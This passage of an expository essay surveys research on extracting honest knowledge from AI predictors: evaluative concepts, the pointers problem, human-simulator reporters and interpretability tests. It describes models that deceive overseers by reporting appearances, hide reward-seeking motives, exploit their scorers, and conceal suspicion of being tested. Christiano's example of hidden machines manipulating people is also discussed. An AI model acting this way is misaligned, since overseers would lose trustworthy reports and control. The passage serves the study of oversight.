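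Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes the central passage from McDowell, who accepts that two situations can't differ in value without differing in some other respect. But he says that however many cases of cruelty we describe in non-evaluative terms, those terms may give us no way to group exactly those cases together. If so, someone who knew only the descriptions couldn't tell which new cases were cruel. This resembles Fodor's argument about money, except that McDowell thinks we may need to understand the evaluative concept itself to see why its cases belong together.

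He was arguing against the idea that a word like "cruel" splits into a description and an attitude, so that people could master the description without sharing the attitude (Croom, *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*). A probe for cruelty relies on a similar assumption, that a purely descriptive classifier can pick out the cruel acts.

Väyrynen collects the examples that philosophers use to support McDowell. Margaret Little's list includes hurting a dog by kicking it, mocking someone who is easily upset and forgetting to invite someone to a party. All of these can be cruel, while the pain of a spinal tap is not, and she sees no way to state what the cruel cases share without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin imagines refusing to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it. The refusal may be cruel, but it can be kind if the child's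 teeth are at risk. Even then, sharing may be kinder if someone has just hurt the child's feelings. He suspects that such variations never end. Debbie Roberts adds that an outsider could not learn to copy a community's use of an evaluative word without engaging with the evaluations behind it.

Readers of *A Test Suite for Concepts* discussed a similar difficulty with honesty. One reader wouldn't call it dishonest to set an ant trap, which deceives ants into carrying poison home, because people don't communicate with ants. Luring enemies into an ambush under a white flag is dishonest in a way that leaking false plans to their spy doesn't seem to be. Another reader suggested that "dishonest" implies disapproval, so we hesitate to apply it to deception we approve of.

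Väyrynen doubts that this is special to evaluation. "Painful" isn't an evaluative word, yet it is just as hard to say what all painful things have in common without mentioning pain. Philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" and "red". He also finds no direct argument for the strong version of shapelessness, the view that no non-evaluative similarity unites the things an evaluative concept applies to. McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against the idea.

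The lack of a definition for cruelty doesn't by itself show that a network will fail to learn the concept, since image classifiers recognise horses well without being given a definition. This is encouraging for someone building a probe.

### Finite learners

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that a pattern must exist. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

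1. People learn a word like "game" or "wrong" from a limited number of examples.
2. They can then apply it to cases they have never met.
3. The best explanation is that they have picked up something the cases share, even if it is very complicated and nobody can put it into words.

The shared feature may be a set of alternatives joined by "or". If some games involve competition, others skill and others make-believe, all games have at least one of the three. A bare list of every game ever played would not count, because it gives no guidance about whether something new is a game. They also argue that a word applies to things because of what those things are like, and that it would be incredible for people to apply the word "wrong" so consistently if wrong acts had nothing in common underneath.

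Tsu defends shapelessness with several replies. Any such pattern would have to be simple enough for people to learn, and nobody has managed to state one even for "game". Psychologists have found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin, which suggests that they compare cases with typical examples instead of checking for a common feature. People also reason with defaults that have exceptions, such as "birds fly".

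These replies argue against the idea that every case of a concept shares some feature. They are much less of a problem for a network, because "close enough to a typical bird" and "flies unless it is a penguin" are also finite rules that it could learn.

How hard such a rule is to learn depends on how the relevant facts combine. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) gives an example in which we judge an act wrong because it breaks a promise, then right when we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. Each new fact outweighs the earlier ones, so even a linear probe could reproduce the verdicts. Scores of −1 for the broken promise, +10 for the life saved and −50 for the deaths give totals of −1, +9 and −41, which match all three. If every new fact simply reversed the verdict,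 the verdict would be a parity, which ordinary training is very bad at finding. A weighted sum also fails when one fact changes how another counts, as when a promise gives someone a reason to act unless the thing promised is itself immoral. A small non-linear probe could learn this exception if its training examples included both kinds of promise.

Tsu's last reply, which draws on McDowell, is the most troubling for an overseer. He describes an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see filial piety. Someone from elsewhere could watch the dance several times, notice everything the performances had in common, and still not know what else to call pious. According to McDowell, this is because people who share a concept already share a sense of what is important and which things are alike. A child needs only a few examples because it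 shares this sense with its teachers. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument is therefore weaker evidence about machines, since a different kind of learner may need vastly more examples to pick up a pattern that humans learn from fifty.

If McDowell is right, a probe that relies on physical features will eventually fail to detect a new kind of cruelty, unless the predictor also models how people see such situations. His critics think a rule in physical terms exists, in which case a large enough network could learn it. The disagreement matters less once the predictor has to model people, because a human judge is also a physical system that turns observable facts into verdicts. A predictor that can simulate the judge can classify new cases whether or not a shorter rule exists. Neither view implies that a model trained to predict vault footage would learn the concept.

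### What people would call harmful

Concepts used for evaluation help a model predict people. A language model trained on newspapers has to predict whether a jury will convict, what a columnist will condemn and whether two friends will speak again after one steals a bracelet. These outcomes depend on how people judge what happened.

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argues that a model can contain human values without offering any simple way to locate them. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a person contains that person's values, and one of a forest contains its trees, but neither has to represent them simply. Real image networks often do have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees, because they can't pass around molecular detail. He gave a probability of about 70 per cent that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a similarly simple representation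 of human values. He has since explained that he meant the things people value, such as other people and their surroundings, and that he is agnostic about whether the values themselves are natural abstractions. His estimate is therefore stronger support for expecting a simple representation of "person" than of "harm".

A model that predicts human judgments may also learn the concept "what people would call harmful" instead of "harmful". These concepts differ whenever people are ignorant or deceived. In the bracelet example, an owner who never opens the drawer won't know that the bracelet was stolen, and so won't call anyone a thief.

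Suppose engineers fine-tune the model on cases that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and 5 per cent of the labels are wrong. The model could learn either "harmful, with occasional random errors" or "whatever these labellers would say", including their particular mistakes. Each label takes about 0.29 bits on average to encode under the first hypothesis, and none under the second if it predicts the labels exactly. If the second hypothesis takes 1,000 more bits to specify, a learner that selects the shortest overall explanation will switch to it after about 3,500 examples, and collecting more labels of the same kind will then make the problem worse.

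Wentworth's hope for alignment by default depends on avoiding that switch. The labels must be good enough for training to pick out the model's existing concept of human values, but not good enough for the model to learn how people produced them. He admits that it may be impossible to meet both conditions, and puts the chance of success at 10 to 20 per cent even if the model has a simple representation of values. One reader objected that a good predictor would also have concepts for what various groups of people say about values, and that these would fit the labels better. Wentworth basically agreed, and said this was why he expected the approach to fail.

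Human writing contains some evidence that separates actual harm from what people believe is harmful. A novelist can describe a theft that no character ever discovers, and a historian can explain that a remedy everyone trusted was poisoning them. A model has to make this distinction to predict such texts, which seems to give language models an advantage over predictors trained on footage. But this shows only that their training encourages them to learn the distinction, not that fine-tuning on fallible labels will select the concept of actual harm rather than perceived harm.

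Ethics tests can't settle the matter either. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) point out that a test designed for people is valid for a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. Otherwise, a model could answer every question correctly and still understand harm differently from us in cases the test doesn't cover.

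### The pointers problem

Even a perfectly accurate record of human judgments would leave out much of what people value. *The Pointers Problem*, another of Wentworth's posts, starts with an AI system that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. If the pictures don't show it, the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If some pictures show news reports of mass graves, the person ranks those worlds low, and the system may infer that people mainly want to keep genocides out of the news.

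A person can want a killing not to happen whether or not they would ever hear of it. Wentworth therefore describes human values as functions of the latent variables in a person's model of the world. People also care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet or affect, and no choice they make can reveal how much. An AI therefore has to predict the rest of our values from the limited sample that our behaviour shows, which de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

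People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so the inputs to those values can't be complete physical states. This seems to conflict with another reasonable idea, that people care about the world itself and not just their own estimates of it. They want others to be happy, for example, not just to look happy. The pointers problem is to identify which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the variables in a person's head. Sometimes none do, as in Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

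An overseer might fail to get a concept out of a predictor because the concept is missing, or because it is present but unreadable. A third possibility is that the concept has no correct translation. Suppose a seventeenth-century farmer asks a modern veterinary model whether a neighbour has bewitched the cattle. The model may represent exactly what is killing them, yet nothing in it corresponds to bewitching. The answer "no" is true but could leave the farmer thinking that the herd is safe.

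Asking people to rank the system's actions, instead of pictures of the results, doesn't remove the difficulty. People can't work out all the consequences of an action, and some actions won't fit their model of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a medieval person's. The system's predictions may be wrong if it evaluates plans using the human model, but human values may not be defined in its own, better model. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, adds that even with a perfect model of human evaluation, a search for options that look good to people can find ones that aren't good.

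### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

An agent can face the same problem when it improves its own world model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental, its goal is no longer clearly defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

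His proposed method works for models with a finite number of states. The utility function U gives a value to each state of the old model. The agent looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over old states. It can then value a new state by averaging U over that distribution.

The agent searches for φ together with a second map in the opposite direction, so that either model can be used to make the other's predictions. For example, if the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates back, it should get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The two models' sensor predictions should also match. The agent looks for the pair of maps that minimizes the differences between the predicted probabilities.

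De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five cells. The best of ten searches matched each new end to the same old end, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth cell to the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells. The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand in the old third cell, it would now value the new fourth cell at 1 and the middle cell at about a half.

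De Blanc presents the method as a first step and says that it is ad hoc, takes too much computation for large models, and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

Evaluative concepts pose a more basic difficulty. The method matches states by how they behave and what the sensors show, ignoring their names. Suppose the old and new models each have two permanent states, "real diamond" and "perfect fake", which produce the same sensor readings whatever the agent does. Matching real to fake then scores as perfectly as matching real to real, so the agent could end up protecting a fake without detecting an error. The same would happen with a genuine note and a counterfeit if both behaved alike in every situation that the two models cover. Such a method can carry over only the distinctions that affect predictions somewhere in both models.

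### Tiny machines

Christiano argued in 2021 that a mismatch of concepts may be tolerable. He considers an AI system whose plan involves building tiny machines that people have no concept for. When the system translates its world model into human terms, it leaves out the machines. The translation shows people in control, although the machines could easily overpower them or are already influencing their decisions.

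He had expected this to be a severe problem, but came to think it was probably manageable unless something else went wrong first. His main reason is that events people can't understand do damage only through consequences they can understand. If people stay safe, keep their options open and think well, they can eventually learn about the machines and decide what to do, so they don't need to evaluate them today.

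But the machines might corrupt that thinking. Christiano imagines them nudging random-looking events in people's brains so that people choose to make more paperclips. He argues that people can object to this without understanding the machines. People were relying on those events being random, and a systematic slant towards paperclips shows that they weren't.

The slant is hard to notice without knowing what to look for. Suppose people make 10,000 close decisions, each otherwise an even bet, and the machines shift the odds to 52 per cent in favour of the option that leads to more paperclips. That option then wins about 5,200 times, four standard deviations above the 5,000 expected by chance. Someone who knew to count paperclips would notice, but someone who had to check a million unrelated kinds of slant would find about thirty that looked at least as suspicious by chance. People therefore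 depend on the AI system to tell them which kind of slant to check for.

Christiano's argument allows for this. If the system designed the machines to produce paperclips, or understands enough to prevent them from doing so, then it must have reasoned about their long-term effects, and people need access only to that reasoning. Perhaps the machines form a computer that does the scheming by itself. Then the system either has some general grasp of what that computer will bring about or is simulating it in detail, and in both cases there is something to translate. (If nobody, including the system, could foresee the effects, people are in the position they have always been in with new technology.)

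This argument seems right but incomplete, and it greatly shortens the list of concepts an overseer needs. A translator would only have to answer a few questions about whether people are safe, in control and thinking clearly, rather than explain every alien variable in the predictor. But these questions use the concepts that are hard to pin down. The argument also assumes that the system answers them from the information in its world model, and not from what people would conclude by watching, as a human simulator would.

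"Thinking clearly" is an especially difficult concept because a good argument also changes people's brains and pushes their decisions systematically in one direction. Two people could end up with the same beliefs, and even the same brain states, one after hearing good evidence and the other after the tiny machines had altered their brain. The difference lies in how they got there, as with the gift and the theft, and in whether the evidence deserved to persuade them. To warn people about the second case, the system has to distinguish persuasion from tampering roughly as people would on reflection, so even on Christiano's view it needs at least one evaluative concept that matches theirs.

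## Getting honest answers from a model with different concepts

Even if a predictor's internal state contains what its overseer needs to know, such as whether the diamond is really in the vault, whatever the camera shows, the overseer still has to extract that information. The obvious method is to train a reporter on questions people can already answer and hope that it also answers harder ones truthfully. Christiano and colleagues use this method as their baseline, and much of their 2021 report is about why it might fail and whether it can be fixed.

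### Two maps between world models

Christiano also wrote the difficulty out formally that year. A person's world model has three parts that matter here:

- S, the possible histories of the world as the person conceives of them, such as which solid objects exist and how they move;
- P, a probability for each history;
- O, a function that gives the video each history would produce.

The AI system has its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and function O′. The two models have only the videos in common.

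The overseer wants the *intended map* c, which turns each history in S′ into the matching history in S. A direct translator works out what is happening in S′, applies c, and reads the answer off the result. (De Blanc's agent needed a map in the same direction to carry its goal into the five-cell corridor.)

A human simulator does without c and uses a different map,

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)),

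which turns the AI system's history into a video and then into a person's beliefs about what produced the video.

Let REAL′ be the AI system's state for a diamond on its pedestal, and FAKE′ its state for a flawless hack that makes a missing diamond appear present. REAL and FAKE are the matching states in the person's model. Suppose the person believes that one in a thousand ordinary-looking videos of the diamond is a fake.

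| AI system's state | Camera shows | c gives | c* gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL′ | a diamond | REAL | REAL, 99.9% |
| a clumsy hack | a diamond with a visible seam | FAKE | FAKE |
| FAKE′ | a diamond | FAKE | REAL, 99.9% |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and both maps fit those labels. The maps disagree in the third case. Because c* depends on s′ only through the video, nothing the AI system has worked out about the hack can change c*'s answer. If people label the third case anyway, they will call it REAL, and training will reward the human simulator for a wrong answer.

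Training may favor whichever map is simpler to specify. The direct translator needs c, while the human simulator needs the person's whole world model, but much of that model can be inferred from the AI system's because both describe the same world. The person's model is also probably close to the simplest one that predicts everyday scenes, and there is no comparable reason to expect c to be short. Christiano thought it quite plausible that the human simulator would be simpler, though he wasn't very confident in the argument.

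He was drawn to one way of telling the maps apart. In some states near FAKE′, the hack is slightly worse and a person would notice it. The intended map sends all of these states to FAKE or something close to it, but c* jumps from FAKE to REAL where the flaw stops being visible. So one could require that, for any small change t, such as "the camera turns slightly to the left", making the change in S′ and then translating with c gives the same result as translating first and then making the change in S.

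However, somebody has to specify what t does inside the AI system's model. The easiest way to learn that is to watch how the video changes, which reintroduces c*.

### Penalties and their counterexamples

To get better labels, Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera and then label the footage. Suppose there are a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong. However, a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred gets every label right, but still fails when the AI system exploits a fact about transistors that nobody has discovered.

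They therefore look for a penalty to add to the training score that would favour the direct translator even when both reporters fit every label. They play a game in which one side proposes a penalty and the other describes a possible world where that penalty would favour the wrong reporter.

A penalty on complexity could favor the translator because the human simulator has to include the whole human model, whereas the translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. But the translator can become more complex as the predictor grows, while the human model stays the same size. Suppose the human simulator takes 100 million bits to specify, and the question is how many people are in a room. Each layer of physics from people down to the predictor's variables adds 30 million bits to the translator. If the predictor works with atoms, there are three layers (solid bodies,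 molecules and atoms), so the translator takes 90 million bits and the penalty favors it. If the predictor works with fields, one layer further down, the translator takes 120 million bits and the penalty favors the human simulator.

Those figures are invented, and Christiano and colleagues concede that the layers can't go on forever in a world of finite complexity. But they see no obvious limit on the length of the translation, and existing networks already look complicated enough inside for it to be long.

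Penalizing computation time gives the translator a better chance. To answer even one question, a human simulator has to reason through the human model, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out. With a predictor of 10¹³ variables, the lookup might also take a lot of computation, but the translator reuses the predictor's reasoning, which grows along with the predictor. The penalty fails if the training questions don't require much reasoning from a simulated human. Harder questions help only if the translator can still answer them. For instance, neither reporter could answer questions about the contents of an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues consider this penalty much more promising than the complexity penalty, since a cleverly chosen set of questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

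"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads. The predictor computes the theft before it computes the footage, so a reporter that reads only early variables should be reporting on the diamond and not its image. For example, if a robber puts up a fake screen that later rips, the translator can answer "stolen" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, while the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the rip.

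In the counterexample, a very competent robber reverses that order, tampering with the camera first and taking the diamond only if nobody can ever find out.

1. The predictor computes the tampering. It now follows that no person will ever believe the diamond is gone.
2. Later, the predictor computes whether the robber takes the diamond.

A reporter could stop and answer "safe" as soon as it establishes that *either* the diamond is safe *or* people will believe it is, which would happen at step 1. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training questions, the penalty favors it.

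Two further proposals do somewhat better. One is to penalise reporters that work with many predictors, since a human simulator works with any predictor that outputs video, while a translator depends on details of one particular predictor, such as whether its 38th and 187th variables are equal. However, a human simulator can avoid the penalty by memorising its own predictor and giving nonsense answers for all others. Memorising is easy if the predictor has a short description, and even an enormous predictor can have one, as the Game of Life does when a short rule governs a vast grid.

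The other proposal checks whether the reporter's answers are consistent across situations. If two scenes are nearly identical but the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, its answers are suspicious. A bad reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across many scenes, which might be harder than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues suspect it could do this easily, because the checks depend mostly on what people can notice, but they call their argument far from watertight.

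A counterexample of this kind shows that a penalty could fail in some possible world, but it gives little evidence of how often the penalty would fail in ordinary networks. Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50 per cent that there is a method that works even in the worst case.

The layers of physics are the tidiest of the three mismatches in their report, and one they don't consider very likely. A predictor that used an alien sociology should still forecast what individuals say, which is all a human simulator needs. The "messy" mismatch worries them most. Their example is the language model, where researchers can recognise some of the internal structure but a good deal of it remains unfamiliar. A messy predictor has no layers to count, so it is hard even to estimate how long c would be.

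### Cheap truth

Considering only two reporters is a simplification, since many others will also fit the training answers. In mathematical logic, a sentence is true or false under an *interpretation*, which assigns each word something in a chosen domain. If the predictor's internal states are the domain and people's training answers are the sentences, then training a reporter amounts to searching for an interpretation that makes the answers true. Nothing in that search requires "diamond" to refer to whatever the predictor uses to track diamonds. It could refer to the predictor's representation of eggs, if that gave the same answers.

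It is easy to find an interpretation that makes a model's answers true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation, so the answers only need to be consistent, provided there is enough material to build the interpretation from. Even a linear probe is this flexible on a small data set. If a layer has 4,096 activations, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels on 4,000 examples, including random labels.

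More examples will rule out the accidental interpretations, but not one that tracks something that always accompanies the right answer in training, such as the diamond's appearance on camera. One proposed remedy is to train the reporter to imitate people who explain networks piece by piece, so that its answers have to reflect the predictor's structure, but the reporter would also learn those people's misinterpretations.

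A stricter test checks whether the reader has identified the variables that the network computes with. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes how researchers do this. They write a simple algorithm for the task and propose an alignment, which assigns each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network and gives a rule for reading its value there. Then they intervene on the network and check whether it behaves as the algorithm would.

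A good language model will complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". A simple algorithm for completing such sentences needs one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. To test whether a network uses this variable, researchers run the network on another sentence with the opposite order, copy the part of its state that supposedly holds the variable into the run on the original sentence, and check whether the network now outputs the other name. The share of successful swaps is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

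This looks much harder to fake than a probe's score. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it isn't, if the researcher may first rearrange each layer's activations with any reversible function. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as sentences are;
- every layer gives different inputs different activations;
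- every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough parts, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Under these conditions, for *any* algorithm that performs the task, some rearrangement makes that algorithm a perfect causal description of the network. Roughly, the activations still identify the input, so the rearranging function can itself compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap and choose activations that produce that answer.

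Sutter and colleagues then showed that training can find such functions. They tested language models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest had learned the task with the names. With a flexible enough function, the swaps worked perfectly even in models whose weights were still random. In the largest model, swaps with an eight-layer function worked nearly perfectly at every stage of training, although the model started to master the task only around step 3,000.

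When Sutter and colleagues restricted the reader to linear functions, the swaps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. With this restriction the test can fail, so passing it is evidence about the network. But a linear reader misses whatever the network encodes in another way, like the colours of the Othello discs, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a reader should be.

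The theorem guarantees only that a suitable function exists, not that it works on unseen inputs. Testing on new inputs of the same kind isn't enough to expose the problem, because the functions for the random models passed that test. Testing under different conditions is more demanding and closer to what an overseer needs. Restricting the reader doesn't remove the human simulator either, because "looks safe to a person" may be just as linear as "is safe".

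### Probes on questions harder than their labels

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports an early test close to the overseer's situation. It used language models that answer truthfully when the prompt mentions Alice but give false answers to hard questions when it mentions Bob. Probes trained only on Alice's easy questions recovered the truth on Bob's hard ones to a significant extent. Restricting the training to easy questions made the probes only slightly worse on hard ones. A simple probe can therefore sometimes find the right answer when the model gives a false one, even on questions harder than any the probe was trained on. However, these models were trained to make such errors, and the truth might be harder to recover from a model whose errors arise in some other way.

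Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a tougher set of tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some of their methods learn from easy labelled examples. One probe was trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger and then had to judge solutions to maths problems. Other methods use no labels. The best known, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get confident and opposite scores. Truth has that property, but so does whether a person in the prompt agrees with the statement.

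Canavan and colleagues tested that weakness by taking pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, and adding a character who agreed with one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the models represent agreement more prominently than the other two cues. That would be worrying for an overseer, because a human simulator reports what somebody believes.

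In another test, the methods had to label political statements as true or false. The prompt asked about accuracy, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

Detection was also difficult when malicious examples were rare. Canavan and colleagues measured how well each method separated malicious computer commands from safe ones using AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random malicious command as more suspicious than a random safe one (guessing scores 0.5). When at least 99 per cent of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them scored above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons instead of these examples scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

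The methods were also poor at recognising questions without a definite answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political value judgements, the methods gave both about equally confident scores. Methods like these would probably give a confident answer to the farmer who asks whether a neighbour has bewitched the cattle.

More capable models seem easier to read in one respect. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones in six topics. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, worked on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The models' grasp of negation presumably also improves over that range.

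Negated statements differ only slightly from the training data, however, and probes generalise less well to statements that differ more. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task generally fail on others. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), generalisation degrades significantly once judging a statement takes a few steps of computation, which is roughly when a person would most want help.

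*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports the starkest figures, from a 70-billion-parameter model. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on. Those trained on any of five ordinary kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but they missed lies that the model told to please the user. A probe trained on another kind, "expectation-inverted" lying, scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which means that it ranked the false statement above the true one in about 72 per cent of pairs. Someone who knew this could reverse the probe, but they would need labels for the new cases to find out. Probes transferred better between ordinary truth and lies told to please the user in models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants.

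Some high scores may reflect surface cues rather than truth. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) examined a standard truthfulness test in which features such as negation, hedging and length help give away the true answer. Classifiers trained on that test performed poorly on new questions that reversed those cues.

### Explaining activations in words

A probe is trained to detect one concept, which someone has to choose in advance. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning a large dictionary of features and representing each activation as a combination of a few of them, but a person or another model then has to interpret the features. A newer approach trains a language model to describe activations in words, which is close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues described.

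Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such explainers on about a million examples. An explainer receives activations and a question, such as whether a text is positive or which words come next. They tested the explainers on models that others had trained to keep secrets, although the explainers had not been trained on activations from models altered in this way. In one test, the model hints at a secret word but never states it. The explainer named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. On a task where models follow hidden instructions, it scored 59 per cent against 52.

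An explainer may succeed using only information that is already in the text, because activations often preserve enough of the input for it to reconstruct the text and answer from that. Like c*, an explainer that does this recovers the observation and then infers what a reader of it would conclude. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on several common tests, a model that saw only the text did as well as or better than explainers that saw the activations. The secret-word test is better evidence because the word appears nowhere in the prompt.

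Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to prevent the shortcut. They split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the explainer to answer questions about the second part from activations in the first. With this and other changes, the explainer's score on their new set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. The explainers still often invent details. After extra training on narrow tasks, the explainers consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

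Asking the same question repeatedly helps catch invented answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3 per cent, though this happened in only 19.4 per cent of cases. Requiring agreement filters out random errors, but it would not correct a reporter that consistently describes how things look rather than how they are.

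Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the human answers from the main stage of training. One model turns an activation into a short text, a second turns the text back into an activation, and both earn reward for an accurate reconstruction. This reward does not directly favor reporting what people would believe. It does not directly favor sensible English either, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by another language model. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French harmed the reconstruction only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

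In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a hidden instruction offering a reward for even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, converted the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. Odd answers became more common, so the explanations had identified something the model used.

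They also gave the explainer to an AI agent to investigate a model that had learned about supposed flaws in the system scoring its answers and learned to exploit them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. Agents with the explainer could identify the motive without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting the scoring system. The explainer's success depended on the layer. Versions trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned particular habits but not the motive behind them, so an overseer who had looked only there might have concluded that the model had no such concept.

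Individual claims in the explanations are often false, though the general theme is usually right. The reconstructions capture only 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. Some of the remainder may be unimportant, but a concept with no convenient human description would be especially likely to be part of it.

The most relevant test for honesty checks whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this suspicion in explanations from 16 evaluations. They found signs in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of the evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. They also found signs in about 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions.

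Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the situation and checked whether the explanations changed too. When they made the test questions more realistic, signs of suspicion stayed level or became rarer. When they pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test", the signs became more common. An owner could check a reporter for the SmartVault in the same way, by staging break-ins and seeing whether its answers change, but this would only cover break-ins that people know how to stage.

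## Training and design choices that make concepts recoverable

Probes and reporters work on an already trained predictor. Developers can also change the predictor itself by giving it more to predict, restricting its architecture, training it on labelled concepts, or exposing it to interventions and varied environments.

| Change | What it can secure | What it relies on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
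| Predict more | Determined | Some forecast depends on the concept itself, not just on how things look | Sensors and data |
| Restrict the architecture | Decodable and used, for whatever variables the network learns | The restriction suits the concept | Less accurate forecasts or more computation |
| Train on labelled concepts | Decodable, and used if forecasts have to pass through the concepts | Correct labels | Labelling, and often some accuracy |
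| Intervene or vary the environment | Determined, and separated from other variables | Different hidden states produce different observations | One or more interventions for each variable |

None of these choices directly ensures that a network will use a concept to extrapolate. A network that computes with the concept may still generalise according to a different feature after fine-tuning on a few examples.

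### Giving the predictor more to predict

A predictor can drop anything its forecasts never depend on, such as what happened to the diamond while a looped recording was playing. The most direct remedy is to train the predictor to also make forecasts that do depend on that information.

Suppose the SmartVault's owner installs two groups of eleven simple sensors. The diamond is equally likely to be present or gone, and each sensor independently gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. A single sensor leaves

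H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

of uncertainty about the diamond, out of one bit to begin with. The majority of a group is wrong only if at least six of its eleven sensors are, which has probability

Σ C(11, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0003, summing over k from 6 to 11.

So the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a group leaves at most about 0.004 bits of uncertainty. (The true figure is about 0.0015 bits, because a majority of eleven to nothing is stronger evidence than six to five.)

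The diamond's presence is therefore nearly a natural latent across the two groups. Because the sensors' errors are independent, it explains everything the groups have in common. It can also be inferred almost perfectly from either group alone. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, any internal state that accounts for what the groups share must determine the diamond's presence to within 2 × 0.004 = 0.008 bits. With one sensor in each group, the bound would be 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing about a variable with one bit of uncertainty.

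Extra sensors also strengthen the training incentive. One sensor's reading gives only 0.32 bits of information about another's, but when the sensors are split into two groups, one group's readings give more than 0.99 bits about the other's. A predictor that forecasts one group's readings from the other's gains nearly one bit by inferring whether the diamond is there.

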